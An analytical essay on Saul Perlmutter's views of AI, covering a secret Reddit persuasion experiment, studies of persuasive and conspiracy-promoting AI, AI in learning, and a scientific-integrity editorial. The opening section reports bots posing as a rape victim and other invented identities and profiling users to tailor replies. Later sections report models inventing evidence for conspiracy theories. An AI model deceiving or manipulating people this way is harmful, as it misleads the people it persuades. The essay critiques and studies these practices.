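### The Reddit bots

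Eagleman told Perlmutter that, in an experiment on a Reddit debate forum, a Swiss team's bots had been six times better than humans at changing minds. He said the bots had used no misinformation, only calmer and more empathetic argument. Perlmutter wondered whether they had used "a distorted subset of facts." When Eagleman answered "Apparently not," Perlmutter said that in that case the bots had been helping people touch reality, which everyone should want more of.

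Eagleman left out the most important part, which is how the researchers ran the experiment. The University of Zurich team secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over several months in a forum with 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The bots sometimes claimed to be a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, or someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter, as 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* first reported. A moderator called such statements "manifestly untrue" in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Another bot scanned users' profiles to help tailor the replies to them, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control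 Experiment on Reddit*.

These life stories were misinformation by any ordinary definition. They were also harder to check than a false statistic, since a reader can look up a number but not a stranger's account of being raped. They cast doubt on Eagleman's lesson about calm reasoning, because some people may have changed their minds out of respect for an invented experience. The case cannot support the ego explanation either, because the users thought they were arguing with people. No published study supports the sixfold figure, as the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

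Perlmutter had asked the right question, and his praise depended on the answer. He was unlucky in the person he asked, but he accepted a welcome answer very quickly for someone who teaches students to look hardest for mistakes in the results they like.

### Whether persuasive AI stays close to the facts

When Perlmutter asked whether the bots had distorted the facts, other researchers had already checked the accuracy of persuasive AI on a much larger scale. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The most persuasive approach, supplying facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

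Much of this evidence was wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use plenty of information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimate that an AI set up to be as persuasive as possible would move people who disagreed with it by 26 points, and 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors don't seem to make the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. Accuracy probably falls because a model that produces a great many facts runs out of true ones.

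Moral reframing, which rewords an argument to appeal to the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring messages to each person added less than half a point. These results count equally against Perlmutter's fear that skilful framing will win people over to extremes and his hope that it will win them over to compromise. Such framing may still help people understand each other.

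The other concerns the stage of training that he hoped to use to promote good will. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and always sent that reply. With freely available models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The Habermas Machine uses the same kind of predictor to find statements people will endorse. Builders can use the method for any goal they choose, and accuracy can suffer if they don't include it as a goal.

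In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the conspiracy experiment in which GPT-4o argued either for or against a theory that the participant had named and was unsure about. The table shows how far participants' belief moved on a 100-point scale and how many of the AI's claims were false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims (for / against) |
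|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Told to use only true claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% / 4.0% |

An instruction to be truthful cut the harm by more than half and did little to weaken the AI's arguments against a theory. But an AI could still mislead people by choosing which true things to mention. In the most accurate quarter of conversations with the standard model, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points. Perlmutter asked about this kind of distorted subset of facts, which checking claims one at a time would not catch.

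The participants could not tell the difference either. With the safeguards removed, they rated the AI that misled them as more collaborative than the one that corrected them, and thought its arguments were stronger. This complicates the essay's suggestion to train AI to optimize human satisfaction, because that might reward the AI that agrees with people's suspicions.

The AI had more effect on what people would say in public when it argued against a theory than when it argued for one. Some participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The share willing to post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after the AI argued for it, even with models that had greatly changed people's private beliefs. The researchers think people are more careful about what they share, partly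 because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, the pride that Perlmutter sees as an obstacle may also keep some falsehoods out of public discussion.

In April Perlmutter had urged AI researchers to build systems that help everyone deal with reality, and the same experiment shows how much depends on those researchers. Costello and colleagues told four leading models of the time to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a model that resists such instructions. But safeguards in the leading models would not stop everyone, because Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, and models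 of that size can run on a laptop.

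## AI in learning and research

An AI can leave people wrongly believing they have understood something, even when everything it tells them is true. Perlmutter raised this worry in December 2025 on *In Good Company*, the podcast of Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norges Bank Investment Management, the organization that invests Norway's oil fund. AI was probably a small part of their conversation, which Tangen's organization advertised as being about doubt, humility and productive disagreement.

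Khan (2025), in *Nobel Laureate Discusses Artificial Intelligence's Role in Critical Thinking Education*, gives the fullest account of Perlmutter's remarks. Perlmutter said AI can give students the impression that they have learned the basics before they have, so they may start relying on it before they can do the work themselves. He also said current systems are very good at sounding too sure, and that people may accept an answer because they see it typed on a screen. Khan used AI tools to draft the article, so its exact wording deserves some caution.

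Briefly's *A Nobel Prize-winning physicist explains how to use AI*, which condenses a Business Insider report on the interview, describes the danger of AI as an illusion of understanding, though "illusion" seems to be the reporter's word. Its only direct quotation from Perlmutter is about the benefit. He says people who have learned many ways of approaching a problem can often use AI to find a fact they are missing. His view, putting the two points together, is that AI helps people who already know how to think through a problem and misleads those who don't.

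He also briefly compared AI to calculators, which once caused similar alarm in schools. Pupils need to be able to estimate that 19 × 21 is about 400 to notice that an answer of 3,990 must come from a wrong key. Perlmutter wants the habits of mind he teaches to help people catch AI's errors in the same way. But unlike a calculator, a chatbot also explains its answer clearly, which makes people feel they have understood.

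The illusion is older than AI. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people think they understand everyday devices such as zippers much better than they do, and rate their understanding lower after trying to explain how one works. Experts also use simplified pictures, but they know where the pictures fail. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *AI is changing science* describes how the physicist William Phillips made this point at Lindau with his tie, which showed electrons circling the nucleus like planets. Physicists find this image useful even though they know atoms don't look like that. A student who gets it from a chatbot could describe it just as fluently without knowing that it is wrong.

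### What experiments show about learning

The best-known experiment on this question, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), supports Perlmutter's worry but doesn't test his whole claim. It involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam without help.

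The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their notes and textbook, with an ordinary chat version of OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a tutor version. They gave the tutor version the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, and told it to offer hints instead of answers. The table compares each AI group with the pupils who practised without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
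|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 as a tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils who had used ordinary GPT-4 did not realise they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. This closely matches what Perlmutter described.

However, Bastani and colleagues varied the tool, not the pupils' ability to think. The tutor's hints prevented the harm without anyone teaching the pupils to question an AI, so some of the responsibility seems to lie with whoever designs the tool. The tutor's users more than doubled their practice scores, but this didn't improve their exam results. GPT-4 also got many of the problems wrong, which current models would rarely do with school mathematics. More accurate answers might reduce the damage, or they might make copying more tempting.

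A proper test of Perlmutter's claim would compare students who had taken a course like his with similar students who hadn't. Both groups would study a new topic with the same AI, predict their exam marks, and then take the exam without the AI. If he is right, the trained group should learn more and predict its marks more accurately. Berkeley could run this test with students on the waiting list for his course.

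Teachers have meanwhile responded to AI in different ways. The Daily Californian's *‘On our own’* (2026) found that almost 60 percent of a sample of Berkeley courses allowed some use of AI. Every humanities class in the sample banned it, and the only two classes that encouraged it were in advanced engineering. A Fields Medal-winning Berkeley mathematician has stopped grading homework and thinks in-person exams are the only solution left to AI cheating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fields Medal-winning UC Berkeley professor ends graded homework due to AI cheating*. Such exams would at least show students how much they can do without AI.

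Other teachers want to change what they teach. Carnegie Mellon University's *Navigating the AI Era with a CMU Focus on Critical Thinking* (2026) describes courses that instructors have redesigned around AI, including one approach that focuses on the decisions behind a computer program. Carron's *With AI, we need to reconsider what it means to learn* (2026) reports that Dan Schwartz, who studies learning at Stanford, thinks teachers need to work out what students should learn, and that this is a bigger question than whether to allow AI in class. Perlmutter had already suggested giving up some school science to make room for scientific thinking.

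### The ChatGPT exercise

Asked at Lindau in July 2024 what teachers should do about the large amount of AI-written work, Perlmutter said he gives his students ChatGPT's output and asks them "to see what is wrong with it" and why it fell short as scientific thinking. The students compare its reasoning with a more rigorous analysis, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT essays show students how not to think* (2024).

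The exercise also addresses a complaint he made in Sydney, that schools teach students to write essays arguing for their own point when they should be trying to find out how they are wrong. A chatbot can write that sort of essay in seconds. He also said that students often teach themselves large amounts of content but find it much harder to find thoughtful people talking to each other. Analyzing an essay as a class gives them some of that conversation.

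Khan reports that by December 2025 the course covered 24 concepts, and that Perlmutter was asking students how AI could make each one easier to use in daily life. He also asked how each concept could help them tell whether an AI was fooling them.

The original exercise depends on the AI making mistakes that students can see, which was a safe assumption in 2024. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a physicist who tried using an AI for research writes that language models can already do all graduate coursework. If so, their answers to typical homework questions will often have no flaws, and an undergraduate will have little chance of finding any that exist.

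As models make fewer errors, a student who suspects that an answer is flawed is also more likely to be mistaken. Suppose a student notices 80 percent of the flawed answers but objects to 20 percent of the sound ones. The table shows the results for 100 answers.

| Flawed answers | Flaws the student catches | Sound answers the student rejects | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
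| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 17% |

The student is equally skilled in both cases, but most of the objections to the better AI are mistaken. A student who noticed this might sensibly stop objecting, and would then miss all five flaws. If the teacher announces that something is wrong, the exercise gives no practice with this problem, because students already know they should object.

A teacher could fix this by mixing sound answers with flawed ones and not revealing which are which until the students have judged them. This borrows from blind analysis, and it would let the class count how often they accepted a flawed answer or rejected a sound one. Students could also ask an AI for its confidence in each of a hundred answers that the teacher can check, to see whether it is still as overconfident as Perlmutter says.

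Students could also look for what an answer leaves out. If one student asks about a policy as a supporter and another asks as an opponent, the class can compare which facts each received. A strong model's answers may contain no false statements and still give the two students different impressions of the evidence.

None of this would detect the illusion of understanding, because even a perfect answer can produce it. To detect it, the teacher has to test the student. For example, students could read an AI's explanation, rate how well they understand it, and then explain it the next day without the AI. By comparing the rating with their explanation, they would see how far they had fooled themselves, which Perlmutter's course is supposed to teach them to notice.

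### How much a researcher needs to know

Perlmutter uses AI for things he hasn't learned, such as the programming languages he mentioned to Galvin in 2024. This seems to conflict with his later advice that students learn the basics first.

The conflict mostly goes away if "the basics" means being able to check the result. Perlmutter may not know a programming language's grammar, but he knows what a program for analysing supernovae should do, and he can test it on data where he already knows the answer. The physicist in *Vibe physics* likewise chose a problem of the kind normally given to second-year graduate students, so that he knew the answer and could check every step. A beginner using the same AI would get the same program but be much less able to judge whether it was right.

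It is debatable which basics people still need. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), the Yale physicist Sarah Demers points out that some American physics departments once required doctoral students to read German, because important papers were in German, and dropped the requirement when it stopped being useful. She expects AI to make some of today's skills unnecessary too, but says physicists haven't worked out which ones. If learning a programming language becomes as unnecessary as learning German did, students who skip it may lose very little.

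Perlmutter hopes AI will help scientists talk across specialties, which is a riskier use. This would be valuable in a field like cosmology, which depends on specialists in telescopes, statistics and particle physics. But a smooth summary of another field can't be tested the way a program can, and a researcher who is a beginner in that field may not know enough to see what is missing. The safest use would be to prepare for a conversation with a specialist, who can correct the summary.

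### Brakes and competing programs

Perlmutter worries that people will automate things with AI in science without planning for failure. He used a car's brakes to explain this, and told Galvin that an automated system needs warning signs, a fallback, and fail-safes that catch problems.

An AI-written program that corrects the brightness of supernovae for dust might apply the correction twice, which would make every supernova look brighter and therefore closer than it is. To get a warning, the team could regularly run the program on simulated supernovae whose distances they had chosen. A fail-safe would stop the program from publishing anything after a wrong result, and the fallback might be an older program that the team understands. The physicist in charge could set this up without having written the code, but would need to have considered dust as a source of error.

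According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures, has also argued that trust in scientific AI should rest on testing. Protein predictions are well suited to testing because laboratories can measure a protein's structure and compare it with the prediction. Tests are harder to design for questions nobody has answered. Perlmutter's team expected the expansion of the universe to be slowing down, and a program that rejected their surprising result as an error would have missed the discovery.

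The usual protection in such cases is a second program written by someone else, which is why Perlmutter worries when one program comes to dominate cosmology. He was talking about shared scientific software and did not extend the warning to AI, but it applies there too.

AI could help with this problem by making a second program easy to write. Suppose each of two programs has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious error. If the errors are independent, both programs will be wrong only 1 percent of the time, and even then they will usually disagree. But if the same AI wrote both, it may have misunderstood the task in the same way each time. If half of the errors come from such misunderstandings, both programs will be wrong at least 5 percent of the time, and people will trust the wrong result because the programs agree. To check their results properly, teams should use different models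 or have a person write one of the programs from the physics.

### The joint statement on AI in science

Perlmutter was also one of 24 people, including Blau and Cerf, who signed *Protecting Scientific Integrity in an Age of Generative AI*, an editorial that sets out five principles for researchers. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it on 21 May 2024. The National Academy of Sciences and two Annenberg institutions had brought the group together. Another signatory was Eric Horvitz, who had edited the collection containing Perlmutter's 2023 essay. The editorial is a joint statement, and nothing in it shows which parts Perlmutter wrote or cared about most.

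| Principle | What scientists should do | What model builders should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and attribution | Name the AI tools and settings they used, and credit human and AI sources separately | Publish details of training data and keep old models so that others can repeat a study |
| Verification | Answer for the accuracy of whatever AI helped them produce, and test it for bias | Disclose what a model cannot verify, and have it give well-calibrated confidence |
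| Documentation of AI-generated data | Label it so that nobody mistakes it for real observations | Keep track of synthetic data in training |
| Ethics and equity | Limit harm, respect privacy and consent, and widen access to AI | The same |
| Monitoring and public engagement | Keep studying how AI affects science, and involve the public | Improve accuracy, attribution and explanation |

The editorial also opposes using AI without careful human oversight when deciding on peer review, careers or funding.

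The request for calibrated confidence comes closest to Perlmutter's concerns, since he was still complaining about overconfident AI in December 2025. The archive of old models may matter just as much, because if a company withdraws the model a team used, nobody else can repeat the analysis exactly, however carefully the team described it.

The editorial is weaker on handling failures. It recommends that scientists monitor AI and correct its biases, but has little about the fail-safes and fallbacks that Perlmutter described to Galvin that summer. It also depends on companies choosing to publish details that they may prefer to keep from competitors. Scientists who promise to take responsibility for their results still can't inspect unreleased training data.

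The signatories wanted the National Academies to set up a Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Science, modelled on the academies' existing council for research integrity. It would study new uses of AI and regularly update its guidance, with both users and developers taking part, and they wanted it to respond quickly. Korsen (2024), in *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity*, announced the recommendation, with support from Marcia McNutt, a signatory and then president of the National Academy of Sciences. The signatories had a good case for frequent updates, because the ChatGPT exercise Perlmutter described six weeks after the editorial came out already needs redesigning.
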